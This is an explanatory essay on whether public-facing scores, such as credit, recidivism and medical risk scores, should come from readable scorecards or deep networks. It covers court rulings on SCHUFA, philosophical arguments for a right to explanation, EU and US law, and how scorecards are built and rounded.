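# Simple, readable models or deep networks for scores that the public must understand

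## What does it mean for the public to understand a score?

Banks, schools, courts and online platforms use scores to decide who gets a loan, which pupils pass, whom to release from jail and which posts carry a correction. Each score comes from a scoring model, a rule that turns facts about a person, a text or a source into a number for judging or ranking it. Some researchers want rules short enough for a person to follow, such as a table of points. Others prefer deep neural networks because they often predict better. These networks pass the facts through many layers of arithmetic, with thousands or millions of settings that a computer has tuned on past cases.

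*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerns a woman in Germany, identified as OQ, who was refused a loan. The lender turned her down after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private company that scores consumers on how likely they are to repay. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms. Citing trade secrecy, it refused to tell her which facts went into the calculation or how much each one counted, and it added that the lenders made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case pointed to a gap in the law. If only the lender counted as the decision-maker, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not explain it because it did not have the information.

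OQ's number is an evaluation score, which rates how good, reliable or risky something is. An attribution score instead divides responsibility for a result among sources or contributors. If SCHUFA had told OQ how much each bank's report had lowered her number, those figures would have been attribution scores.

### Three things that go by the name of transparency

People who demand transparency in a case like this may want SCHUFA to publish its code, an expert to be able to follow how the code produces a score, or OQ to be able to follow it herself. A score can meet some of these demands without meeting the others.

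Community Notes, the correction system on the social network X, is an example. Contributors write notes on misleading posts, other contributors rate them, and a note appears in public once enough people with different points of view have rated it helpful. X has published both the algorithm and the data so that anyone can audit them. Experts can follow the algorithm. *Request a Note* (2025) reran it and got the same status as X for 99.7% of notes. Laypeople are much less likely to follow it. The algorithm uses matrix factorisation, which describes every rater and every note by a few numbers and adjusts them all together until they reproduce the ratings as closely as possible. Each note ends up with one number for how broadly raters find it useful and another for how much it divides them. A contributor whose note failed cannot work out either number by hand, since both depend on everybody's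 ratings at once.

Even experts cannot learn much about how X ranks posts in its main feed from the code it has published. When the company, then called Twitter, released its recommendation code in 2023, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained why in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* The code does not specify how to rank posts. Models learn that from users' past behaviour, and Twitter withheld the models and their data on privacy grounds. X released new code in January 2026, and PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported that a neural network had replaced every hand-designed feature. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) still lists a ranking model, its input features and its learned weights among the parts that the public code needs but the release lacks.

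*How the machine thinks*, an article on opacity in classification and ranking, distinguishes deliberate secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the opacity that comes from how machine learning works as obstacles to understanding. Publishing the code removes only the secrecy. The EU court made a similar distinction in February 2025 when it ruled that handing over an algorithm does not count as explaining a decision, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026).

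### Four tests of lay understanding

"OQ could follow it" is still vague. If her lender had used a scorecard, a model that adds up whole-number points for a few facts, it might have looked like the invented one below. The lender approves anyone with 70 points or more.

| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Late payments in the past two years | none: 40; one: 20; two or more: 0 |
| Age of oldest account | five years or more: 30; less: 10 |
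| Share of credit limit in use | under half: 30; half or more: 10 |

An applicant who has two late payments and a seven-year-old account and uses little of her credit gets 0 + 30 + 30 = 60 points and is denied the loan.

The easiest test of whether people understand a score is whether they can name its factors. SCHUFA's answer didn't give OQ enough information to do that. But naming the factors shows little understanding, because a person may know that late payments count without knowing whether they count for two points or forty.

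A harder test is whether a person can recompute the score from her own facts. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed an experiment of this kind, called forward simulation, in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. The experimenter gives people an explanation and an input, and they must work out the model's output, whether or not that output is correct.

Predicting how a change would move the score is even harder. In one version of this task, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call counterfactual simulation, people must find a change that would make the model give the answer they want. Anyone who can recompute a score can do this by trial and error, but the search grows quickly with the number of facts. The search is short here because the applicant already has full marks for her account and her use of credit, so only a change in her late payments can raise her score. Once one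 of them is more than two years old, she has 80 points.

The hardest test is to spot an error and contest it. The error may lie in the facts. If one of the late payments belongs to a stranger with the same name, the applicant can show that her score should be 80 and that she was refused the loan because of the mistake. OQ could dispute entries in her file, but she could not show how they had affected her score. Such mistakes are also more likely when a score uses many facts. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, needs more than 130 entries for each person. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that if clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all forms will contain an error. The share is about 73% for 130 entries (1 − 0.99¹³⁰)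 and about 3% for the three-line scorecard.

The error may also lie in the rule. Sankaran (2024), in *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI*, retells a well-known case in which a model gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. Asthmatics died less often in the hospital records because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit would have sent asthmatics home. The model's builders could see the asthma term and delete it, but they were specialists, and it is unclear how often an applicant would catch such a mistake.

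Contesting a score also takes more than understanding it. The machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that when people have a right to contest a decision, a useful explanation must give clear reasoning that evidence could prove false, and there must be a way to challenge that reasoning and change the decision if the reasoning fails.

Researchers can find out whether people pass any of these tests by asking them to try. Doshi-Velez and Kim rank evidence by how close it comes to real use: experiments with real users on the real task, experiments with ordinary people on a simplified task, and measurements that involve no people, such as counting the terms in a formula. They complain that much of the field relies on the principle "you'll know it when you see it". The number of terms in a formula is weak evidence of how well loan applicants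 understand it, unless someone has first shown that applicants understand formulas with fewer terms better.

### Readable models and black boxes

A readable model, which researchers call "inherently interpretable", is one whose complete rule a person can follow from input to score. Its opposite is a black box, a term Rudin uses for two things: a function too complicated for any human to comprehend, and a function that its owner keeps secret. SCHUFA's model was a black box to OQ because it was secret, and the judgment does not show how complicated it was. Even a simple rule can be kept secret. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its models with logistic regression, a method that adds up weighted facts and converts the sum into a probability. Lipton notes that the company gave interpretability as a reason for this choice, but borrowers still cannot recompute their scores because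 FICO does not publish the exact formula. With the lender Affirm, the obstacle is complexity. It now decides on loans at American checkouts with a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. The model learns from the order and timing of events in a person's credit history, according to PYMNTS's *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can’t See* (2026). Publishing a transformer would end the secrecy, but most borrowers still could not follow how it reached their scores.

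Lipton's paper is the standard warning against assuming that some kinds of model are inherently readable. He separates three properties. A model has simulatability if a person can take the inputs and work through every calculation in reasonable time, which is close to the recomputing test. It has decomposability if each part has its own meaning, as each line of the scorecard does. Algorithmic transparency is a property of the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model, which adds up weighted facts, settles on a single solution, but they cannot prove this for deep networks. A linear model loses simulatability if it has thousands of inputs, and decomposability if those inputs are elaborate mathematical constructions. Lipton concludes that a compact neural network could be more transparent than a sprawling decision tree. Even a weight that looks intuitive can mislead.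 For example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age.

Having a human write the rules does little to make them understandable. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, observe that thousands of intersecting hand-written benefit rules can be more than anyone can hold in mind. They add that even a perfectly legible rule may have effects that its text does not reveal. Their example is a rule that refuses benefits after six months of continuous unemployment, which could discriminate against women on maternity leave. The vocabulary has not settled since Lipton wrote. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still borrows Lipton's three properties and calls interpretability ill-defined.

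The alternative to a readable model is to keep the black box and add a post-hoc explanation, an account of its output that a second method produces after the model is built. The explanation may be a sentence, a picture, a list of similar cases or a simpler model that imitates the original. Its faithfulness is how closely it matches the way the black box computes its output, and an explanation can predict the output correctly without being faithful. Suppose OQ is told that she was refused because her credit history is short, when her score was low because of her many recent applications. If people with short histories also tend to apply often, the explanation will predict most refusals correctly, but OQ will still try to fix the wrong thing.

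### Accuracy, AUC and validity

Accuracy, in its narrow sense, is the share of a model's yes-or-no predictions that turn out right. A useless model can still have high accuracy. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, studied 20,000 applications to a lender in Southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. A rule that predicted repayment for everybody would have been right 84.8% of the time.

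Researchers often report the AUC, short for "area under the curve", which measures how well a model ranks people. It is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. If repayment is the positive outcome, the AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random borrower who repaid above a random one who did not.

| Borrower | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | repaid |
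| Ben | 70 | repaid |
| Cem | 60 | defaulted |
| Dora | 50 | repaid |
| Eli | 30 | defaulted |

Three people repaid and two defaulted, which makes 3 × 2 = 6 pairs of one repayer and one defaulter. Ana and Ben each score above both defaulters, which gives four correctly ranked pairs. Dora scores above Eli but below Cem, which adds one more. The AUC is the share of pairs ranked correctly, which is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike the AUC, accuracy depends on the lender's pass mark. The lender is right about three of the five people with a pass mark of 55, and about four with a pass mark of 65.

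On Alcarva's data, a readable logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.734 and a neural network reached 0.792. This means the network correctly ordered about six more of every hundred random pairs of applicants with different outcomes. The network also widened a disparity between groups, which neither accuracy nor AUC measures. Before any correction, a disadvantaged minority received favourable decisions at 67% of the rate of other applicants under the regression and 58% under the network.

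Validity is how well a score tracks what its makers want to measure. Accuracy and AUC compare a score with a recorded outcome, which may be a poor stand-in for that. COMPAS, for example, predicts arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on what people do. Validity can also decline with use. Lipton points out that borrowers can raise their score by requesting higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which improves their debt ratio but not their ability to repay.

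### The argument for simple models

With these terms in place, the case for readable models comes down to seven premises:

1. People have a claim to understand the scores that others use to judge them.
2. A person can read some scoring models from start to finish.
3. Choosing a readable model costs little accuracy.
4. A post-hoc explanation of a black box is no substitute for a model that people can read.
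5. People do understand simple scores.
6. Understanding brings accountability, a condition in which those who make a score must give reasons for it, others can show them to be wrong, and they must then correct it.
7. A simple public score still measures what it should.

If all seven premises are true, scores that the public must be able to check should come from readable models. The next sections test the premises in turn.

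Few people assert all seven. Rudin argues hardest about accuracy and explanations. She calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data made up of meaningful facts, and reports that she has yet to find a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box. Her evidence is largely comparisons between models, which cannot show what loan applicants understand or whether anyone corrects a score after a complaint. Lipton found in 2016 that research on interpretability had little to offer on contesting decisions, and he warned against giving up predictive power merely to placate institutions that distrust new methods. Doshi-Velez and Kim would also limit when understanding is required. They think a machine that sorts mail by postcode needs no explanation, because its mistakes are minor or its record is long. Explanations are needed, they say, when designers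 cannot write down everything they care about, as when a lender wants its approvals to be fair.

That narrower claim covers a loan like OQ's, but a readable rule alone would not have got her the loan. An applicant with the invented scorecard can prove that a stranger's late payment took 20 points off her score. She still needs someone with a duty to correct the file, and a lender with reason to believe that 80 points still mean what they did before every borrower had read the table.

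## Are people owed a score they can follow?

Philosophers have argued that people have a moral claim to understand the scores used to judge them, and since 2023 European courts have been working out what legal right they have to an explanation. Such a right does not necessarily require a simple model. A lender that uses a neural network might satisfy it by sending applicants a letter that clearly explains their scores.

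### What people need explanations for

In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced a model called IMPACT to evaluate teachers and used the results to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and its developer kept the details secret, so teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how anyone who couldn't explain a measure could justify judging people by it. In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh retells the case and argues that people in this position have a right to an explanation.

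Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. A proposed limit counts as a right if it protects an important and widely shared interest from a real threat, nothing else would protect that interest equally well, and nobody could reasonably object to the burdens it imposes.

People have an interest in what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, which covers having a say in the rules, planning their lives so as to meet them, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes or unfairness. This interest matters most where an institution has power over people who cannot realistically avoid it. Vredenburgh draws a comparison with punishment, which most people think is legitimate only if the offender had a fair chance to obey the law, and nobody has that chance if the law is secret. Similarly, a borrower who doesn't know what lowers her score cannot work on raising it,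 and in Germany she can hardly stay out of the system. SCHUFA says it holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations.

Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that people need explanations, not only evidence of wrongdoing. Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013, took personality tests as part of the applications, and was not hired. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the federal agency for equal employment without having been given any explanation. But few applicants have a lawyer for a father, and most would not guess from the word "red" that an employer might have broken the law. To see what is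 wrong with a test, they need to know why the employer thinks it is relevant to the job. Vredenburgh concludes that decision-makers owe people both the rule and the main reasons for it. People who want to plan ahead also need to know what generally produces the outcome that the rule rewards, such as which habits help borrowers to repay.

An accurate explanation of a complex model may be too hard for most people to use, an easy one may be wrong, and writing a personal explanation for everyone would be expensive. Vredenburgh proposes that decision-makers describe their rules in general terms and that people get free help from experts, much as caseworkers help welfare claimants. A bank could then use a complex model to make decisions and a simpler set of rules to explain them.

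Vredenburgh's evidence that a general description can be enough comes from Australia, where the government used an algorithm to find people who had received too much in benefits. The algorithm spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for six months, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other six. The algorithm would put her income at 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing, and she could get a debt notice for benefits she was entitled to. After campaigners publicised the method, people could correct such notices without learning how the system had handled their own files. This is good evidence for publishing rules, but the rule here was a single division that almost anyone can follow. An outline of a neural network might not have helped people as much.

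Vredenburgh admits that simple rules may describe some complex models inaccurately. The right to an explanation does not apply when little is at stake. When the stakes are high and a decision distributes harms or entitlements, the right forbids opaque procedures that give people no chance to learn how to meet the rules. For benefits, it allows rougher explanations as long as everyone is equally well placed to use them. Vredenburgh groups credit with entitlements, not benefits. The argument could therefore forbid a lender to use a neural network, but only if nobody can explain the network accurately enough for borrowers to act on the explanation.

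Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Vredenburgh concedes part of this. Someone whose benefits the state has stopped cannot use an explanation to overturn the decision if there is no appeal, and where banks use many different scoring models, a borrower has less need to understand any one of them.

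### Reasons that everyone could accept

Vredenburgh starts from what people can do with an explanation, whereas Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, starts from the decision-maker's power, which needs a justification whether or not the person affected can use that justification. In Binns's main example, a bank's automated system rejects a loan application, and the bank may face some sanction if the applicant finds its justification inadequate.

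Someone then has to decide what counts as an adequate justification. The bank might cite its model's past success, the science behind its test or, in a fanciful example from Binns, divine providence. Accountability becomes a formality if the bank can judge its reasons by its own standards. But if the applicant's standards apply instead, a person who distrusts all statistics can reject even the most accurate and fair score.

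Binns's solution is public reason, an idea from political philosophy. It holds that rules that bind everybody must rest on reasons that all reasonable people could accept, whatever their religion or moral outlook. A bank may appeal to equal treatment or widely accepted science, but not to a doctrine that only some of its customers share. This requirement can also rule out accurate predictors. Women may drive more responsibly than men on average without their sex being the cause. People who think that only causes justify different treatment could then reasonably object to an insurer that prices by sex. Public reason also restricts complaints, so a tenant whom landlords used to favour for his religion cannot object when a fairer score removes that advantage.

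Binns thinks that if a bank can explain a refusal only by saying that a neural network produced it, we may decide that its justification fails by default. He does not expect this to happen often, because many systems use simpler models and researchers have methods for explaining individual outputs of complex ones. Sometimes a system's purpose also matters more than how it works. For example, people may care more about whether a search engine favours popular or authentic results than about how it ranks them.

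By this argument, a readable model does not justify a lender's decisions by itself. The invented scorecard from the previous section gives 30 points for an account that is at least five years old. An applicant can read that line and add up her score without learning why the lender thinks an old account deserves 30 points, how often the score is wrong, or why the pass mark is 70. On Binns's view, a lender that used a neural network but published its error rates and defended its pass mark would have done more to justify its decisions than a lender that published only the scorecard.

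### Medicine, human judges and expert judgement

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) uses this history to argue that medical AI should not have to be explainable. When knowledge of causes is incomplete, he argues, showing through careful tests that a system is accurate matters more than being able to explain its results. Patients could die if hospitals gave up accuracy to get explanations.

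Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply that a system helps patients only if clinicians use it well. Clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate black box, which gives designers a reason to build interpretable systems. This argument depends on how clinicians behave, so it cannot show that interpretable systems save more lives in general.

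London's argument is harder to apply to credit. A doctor and a patient both want the patient to recover, and a trial can count recoveries. A lender and an applicant have partly opposed interests, and the lender sees repayment only from people it lends to, so an applicant it wrongly turns away can't show that the score was mistaken. Accuracy on past records can mislead in medicine too, as with the pneumonia model that rated asthmatics as low-risk. London's standard would require a test that exposes such errors. Lenders could run one by approving some low-scoring applicants at random, but they would have to accept the losses.

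Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics of algorithms apply a double standard. They review evidence that human decision-making is often opaque too, and suspect that people overestimate how transparent human decision-makers can be. For example, a loan officer may sincerely give a reason that played no part in her decision. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that explanations of algorithms should resemble the everyday reasons people give each other, and need not describe a system's inner workings.

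In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill divides the objection into two steps. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as a human decision-maker. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that AI should be more transparent. Hill disputes the second step, arguing that a person can admit that humans are opaque and still worry about AI because it is opaque in a very different way. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh defend the double standard outright and describe two kinds of situation that justify it.

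Scale is another reason to ask more of an algorithm than of a person. An odd rule in SCHUFA's model can affect a person at every lender that buys the score, whereas a loan officer's odd habits affect only the people who come to her desk, and they can try another branch. Vredenburgh's argument needs no double standard, because it requires explanations from any powerful institution that people cannot avoid, including an opaque bureaucracy. The objection by Zerilli and colleagues is more damaging to the demand for readable models. People accept a loan officer's reasons without following every step of her thinking, so requiring that they be able to follow every step of a machine's calculation needs a further argument.

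The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2022) that demanding public reasons for decisions can make the decisions worse. Experts often act on reasons that outsiders lack the training to appreciate. If they must justify everything to the public, they may invent reasons that sound better than their real ones, or do only what they can easily defend. For example, an experienced teacher who recognises an original essay but can't prove its originality to parents might begin to mark spelling and length, which she can count in front of them. Nguyen does not want to abolish transparency, because it also exposes corruption and bias. He thinks trust and transparency conflict, and that people can only manage the conflict by compromise.

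Scorecards are especially open to this criticism because a table that everyone can read leaves little room for judgements that only experts can make. Vredenburgh's free experts would ease the problem, since a decision-maker could give technical reasons to an expert acting for the person affected. This works better for credit than for essays, because a credit bureau's reasons are mostly statistical and an independent statistician can check them, whereas two good teachers may disagree about originality and have no calculation to settle it. But if only the expert understands the reasons, the person affected still has to trust someone else's account of her score.

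### Two rulings of the EU Court of Justice

The main European rules on explaining scores are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). As Blasek (2025) outlines, Article 22 in principle prohibits purely automated decisions about people. One of its exceptions lets national law permit such decisions if that law includes safeguards. Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

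In OQ's case, C-634/21, a German court asked whether calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision, even though a lender uses the score later. On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice held that it can, if the lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. In such cases the credit agency SCHUFA can no longer avoid the duty to explain by saying that the lender makes the decision.

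The second case, C-203/22, was about how much a scoring company must tell the people it scores. A mobile phone company in Austria refused to extend a woman's contract, which cost 10 euros a month, because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet had rated her too low. When she asked the bureau for her score, it sent her one that showed excellent creditworthiness, and it refused to explain further, citing trade secrecy. *Explaining credit scores* (Langenbucher and Bauer, 2025) reports that an expert for the Austrian court thought the bureau should disclose her data, the values it had derived from them and how its model turned those values into a score, and should also list other consumers it had scored by the same rules.

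The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that the woman was entitled to a precise and easily understood explanation of the procedures and principles by which the company had used her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step of the calculation would satisfy this right, because a person needs to understand the explanation to contest a decision or ask for a human to review it. The complexity of a company's model does not excuse an obscure explanation. If the company believes that an answer would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a court or a data protection authority, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's.

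The court suggested that a company could tell a person how much different data would have changed her score. The lender with the invented scorecard could tell its applicant that one fewer late payment would have got her the loan. A lender with a neural network can comply without replacing it, because it can produce the same kind of statement by changing one entry and running the model again.

Langenbucher and Bauer think that this solution gives scoring companies too much discretion. A person cannot follow a complex formula, but an expert working for her might, and she cannot give the expert the formula unless she has a right to it. The company also chooses which changes to report. It could tell a borrower about her late payments and leave out a factor that would embarrass it in court, and nobody outside the company could easily find out. Langenbucher and Bauer propose that a neutral body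 with access to the model write the explanations. This body would do part of the work that Vredenburgh gives to free experts, but unlike them, it would see the model itself.

### The German ruling and the new statute

The German Federal Court of Justice applied both judgments on 21 October 2026, in four parallel cases against SCHUFA. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes one of them in detail. In October 2023 SCHUFA sent a man a letter with a table of the scores it had passed on about him in the previous twelve months. Each score came with a probability that he would pay his debts and marks between "++" and "–" for groups of data, such as earlier payment problems or the length of his credit history. For enquiries from the same bank, the probability ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and SCHUFA did not explain why in the letter. He sued to find out how SCHUFA had calculated the scores.

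An appeal court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to tell a consumer more about his scores. The Federal Court set that order aside and sent the case back because the Dresden judges had thought it irrelevant whether the scores had harmed him. It held that the GDPR entitles him to an explanation of a score only if a third party relied on it heavily in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with him. He may therefore get no explanation of his "base score", which SCHUFA says it calculates only for the consumer's information.

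The claimant has to prove that the score was decisive, although he cannot see how the bank made its decision. The court made this easier. If SCHUFA sent a score to a company, and the company decided against him about a contract around the same time, courts will presume that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA casts doubt on it. Several German appeal courts had demanded stronger proof. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes the presumption but objects that people gain the right to an explanation of a score only after it has harmed them. On Vredenburgh's account that is a serious gap, since a person who wants to improve her score before she looks for a flat needs the explanation in advance.

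Once the right applies, the 2023 letters do not satisfy it. According to Pfitzer, SCHUFA must explain the criteria behind its scores, the relative weight of each group of data, and obvious puzzles such as widely differing scores. It need not supply a complex formula or describe every step. Nicolas (2026) notes in *SCHUFA-Urteil* that the Dresden court still has to decide how detailed the explanation must be.

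The Federal Court also held that the GDPR gives people no right to an explanation of how informative a score is, because the right of access does not cover the scientific soundness of a scoring model. This leaves out much of what Binns asks for. A person can learn how SCHUFA calculated her score but has no right under the GDPR to evidence that the score was a good reason to refuse her.

Pfitzer then discusses section 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, which has applied since 20 November 2026 and was meant to give scoring a secure legal basis after the judgment in OQ's case. According to Schaaf's *Schufa* (2026), SCHUFA must now disclose what influences its score most. A legislative draft from early 2026 also banned the use of address data in scores without exception, and the digital industry association Bitkom (2026) objected. Such a ban would still allow a complex model that doesn't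 use addresses. By then, SCHUFA had begun to replace the disputed scores with a new one that uses twelve published criteria, and it plans to finish by the end of 2028, according to taz's *Urteil des Bundesgerichtshofs* (2026).

### Refused credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer, but they have to disclose less. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that turns down an applicant must tell her the specific principal reasons or inform her that she can ask for them. It can't just say that her score was too low. However, the official commentary on the regulation says the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. With the invented scorecard, the lender would have to name her late payments, but it would not have to disclose the 40 points she had missed or the pass mark of 70.

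The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that interprets these rules, said in a 2022 circular that a lender cannot excuse itself by saying its algorithm is too complex to explain. The agency has since retreated from much of its earlier guidance, withdrawing 67 documents in May 2025. But the duty to give reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, which such guidance only interprets. The agency's November 2025 proposal to amend Regulation B concerned discrimination and would not change the notices. A lender that uses a transformer, as Affirm does, therefore owes a refused applicant the same notice as a lender that uses a table of points.

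The notice may still be of little use to the applicant. It gives four reasons without weights, so she cannot tell which one to work on first or recompute her score. She can name some of the factors, and the reasons may help her spot a wrong entry in her file, but she cannot use them to check the rule.

### The EU AI Act, and whether any law requires a simple model

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or grade students. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects, and the person must believe it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the part the system played and the main elements of the decision. A refused borrower would ask the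 bank, whereas the judgment in OQ's case lets her ask the credit bureau. The article applies only where other EU law does not already give her the same right.

She will probably have to wait for it. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and grading, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). One of the postponed duties, Article 13, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret their output. Article 13 comes closer than Article 86 to regulating the model itself, but a developer can meet it by supplying good instructions with a complex model.

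These laws require an account that the person can understand, but they let the scoring company or lender choose how to calculate the score, so none of them requires a simple model. The German ruling favours simple models the most, because SCHUFA must explain how it weighs groups of data against each other. A scorecard lists those weights in its table. In a neural network, the effect of a late payment may depend on everything else in the file, so a single weight for it would be an approximation. The courts have not yet decided how rough an approximation may be.

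## Which scoring models can a person read?

Scorecards, short rule lists, small decision trees and additive models (which use one curve for each fact) can all be readable. Scorecards are the easiest to follow and additive models the hardest, but any of them becomes unreadable if it grows large enough.

### Scorecards

Doctors use a scorecard called CHADS₂ to estimate the risk of stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation, a kind of irregular heartbeat. Rudin and Ustun, in *Optimized Scoring Systems*, call it arguably the most widely used predictive model in medicine.

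| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Congestive heart failure | 1 |
| High blood pressure | 1 |
| Age 75 or over | 1 |
| Diabetes | 1 |
| Earlier stroke or mini-stroke | 2 |

| Total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of stroke within a year | 1.9% | 2.8% | 4.0% | 5.9% | 8.5% | 12.5% | 18.2% |

A 78-year-old woman with diabetes has 2 points and a risk of 4.0%. She can also see that an earlier stroke would have added as many points as her age and diabetes together. According to *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016), a panel of experts chose the factors and points.

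When analysts build a card from data, they often start with a logistic regression. Suppose a lender's regression uses three yes-or-no facts to predict default. A recent late payment has a weight of 0.7, an earlier default 1.4, and an account at least five years old −0.35. The sum starts from −2.1, a constant called the intercept:

x = −2.1 + 0.7 (late payment) + 1.4 (earlier default) − 0.35 (old account)

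risk = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Few people can work this out in their heads. Dividing every weight by 0.35 gives 2, 4 and −1 points, and the intercept becomes −6. If s is an applicant's total, then x = 0.35 × (s − 6), and the lender can calculate the risk for each total in advance. On this card, a lower total means a lower risk.

| Total | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
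| Risk of default | 8% | 11% | 15% | 20% | 26% | 33% | 41% | 50% |

An applicant with a late payment and an earlier default has 2 + 4 = 6 points. That makes x zero and her risk 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. An old account would lower her score to 5 points, making x −0.35 and her risk about 41%. The card gives the same risks as the regression because the weights divide evenly.

*Pre-AF 13* (2026) used the same method to predict atrial fibrillation. It cut the model to nine predictors, divided the weights by the smallest one and rounded the results, so that doctors could use the scorecard on paper at the bedside.

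A card with whole-number points can still be hard to use. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) notes that unequal weights require arithmetic at the bedside, whereas with a checklist the doctor only counts the items that apply. Overlapping lines can also mislead readers. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) includes a seven-line card that predicts whether someone will be arrested again, using only age and the number of prior offences. It gives 2 points for being 52 or younger, 2 more for 33 or younger, 2 more for 23 or younger and 4 more for 20 or younger. A 19-year-old therefore gets 10 points for age, but a reader who assumes that only the "20 or younger" line applies will count 4.

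Length also limits which scorecards a person can read. *RegScore* (Grzeszczyk, Szczepański and colleagues, 2025) describes cards that estimate blood pressure in the artery to the lungs. It allows decimal weights to improve the predictions and tests cards with 5 and with 50 factors. A patient could check the 5-factor card with a calculator, but would probably lose her place in the 50-factor one.

### What rounding can cost

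Weights rarely divide as neatly as those in the example. If the lender had rounded its weights without dividing them first, the late payment and the earlier default would each count for 1 point, the old account would count for 0, and the intercept would be −2. An applicant with only a late payment and one with only an earlier default would then both have an estimated risk of 27%, instead of the regression's 20% and 33%.

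Liu and colleagues give the example of a model with weights of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15. Rounding turns them into 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The last three factors disappear, and the first factor now counts the same as the third, although its original weight was 75% larger.

Ustun and Rudin used real data to measure how much rounding the weights harms a scorecard. In a set of telemarketing records, rounding reduced every weight to zero, so the scorecard gave every customer the same 11.9% chance of opening an account. In records of 22,530 released prisoners, rounding left only one factor, and the scorecard's AUC for predicting rearrest was 0.555, barely better than guessing. A five-factor scorecard built with their own method reached 0.699.

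They also tried a common remedy, scaling the weights up until the largest is 5 and then rounding. This improved the ranking of the prisoners, giving an AUC of 0.692, but the predicted risks were wrong by 24 percentage points on average, compared with 2.4 for their own card. Larger weights push predictions towards 0% and 100% unless the risk table reverses the scaling, as the lender's table does by multiplying by 0.35.

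### Searching for the best card

Ustun and Rudin's method, RiskSLIM, avoids rounding a finished model. It searches among whole-number cards for the one that minimises

(1/n) Σ log(1 + e^(−yᵢsᵢ)) + C₀ × (number of factors).

Here n is the number of people in the data and sᵢ is person i's total, including the intercept. The outcome yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and −1 if it did not. The first part measures fit as an average loss. A person adds 0.11 to the sum if the card gave a 90% chance to what happened, 0.69 if it gave 50%, and 2.30 if it gave 10%. The second part adds a penalty, C₀, for every factor. If C₀ is 0.01, a factor is kept only if it lowers the average loss by more than 0.01. In Ustun and Rudin's tests, each weight had to be a whole number from −5 to 5.

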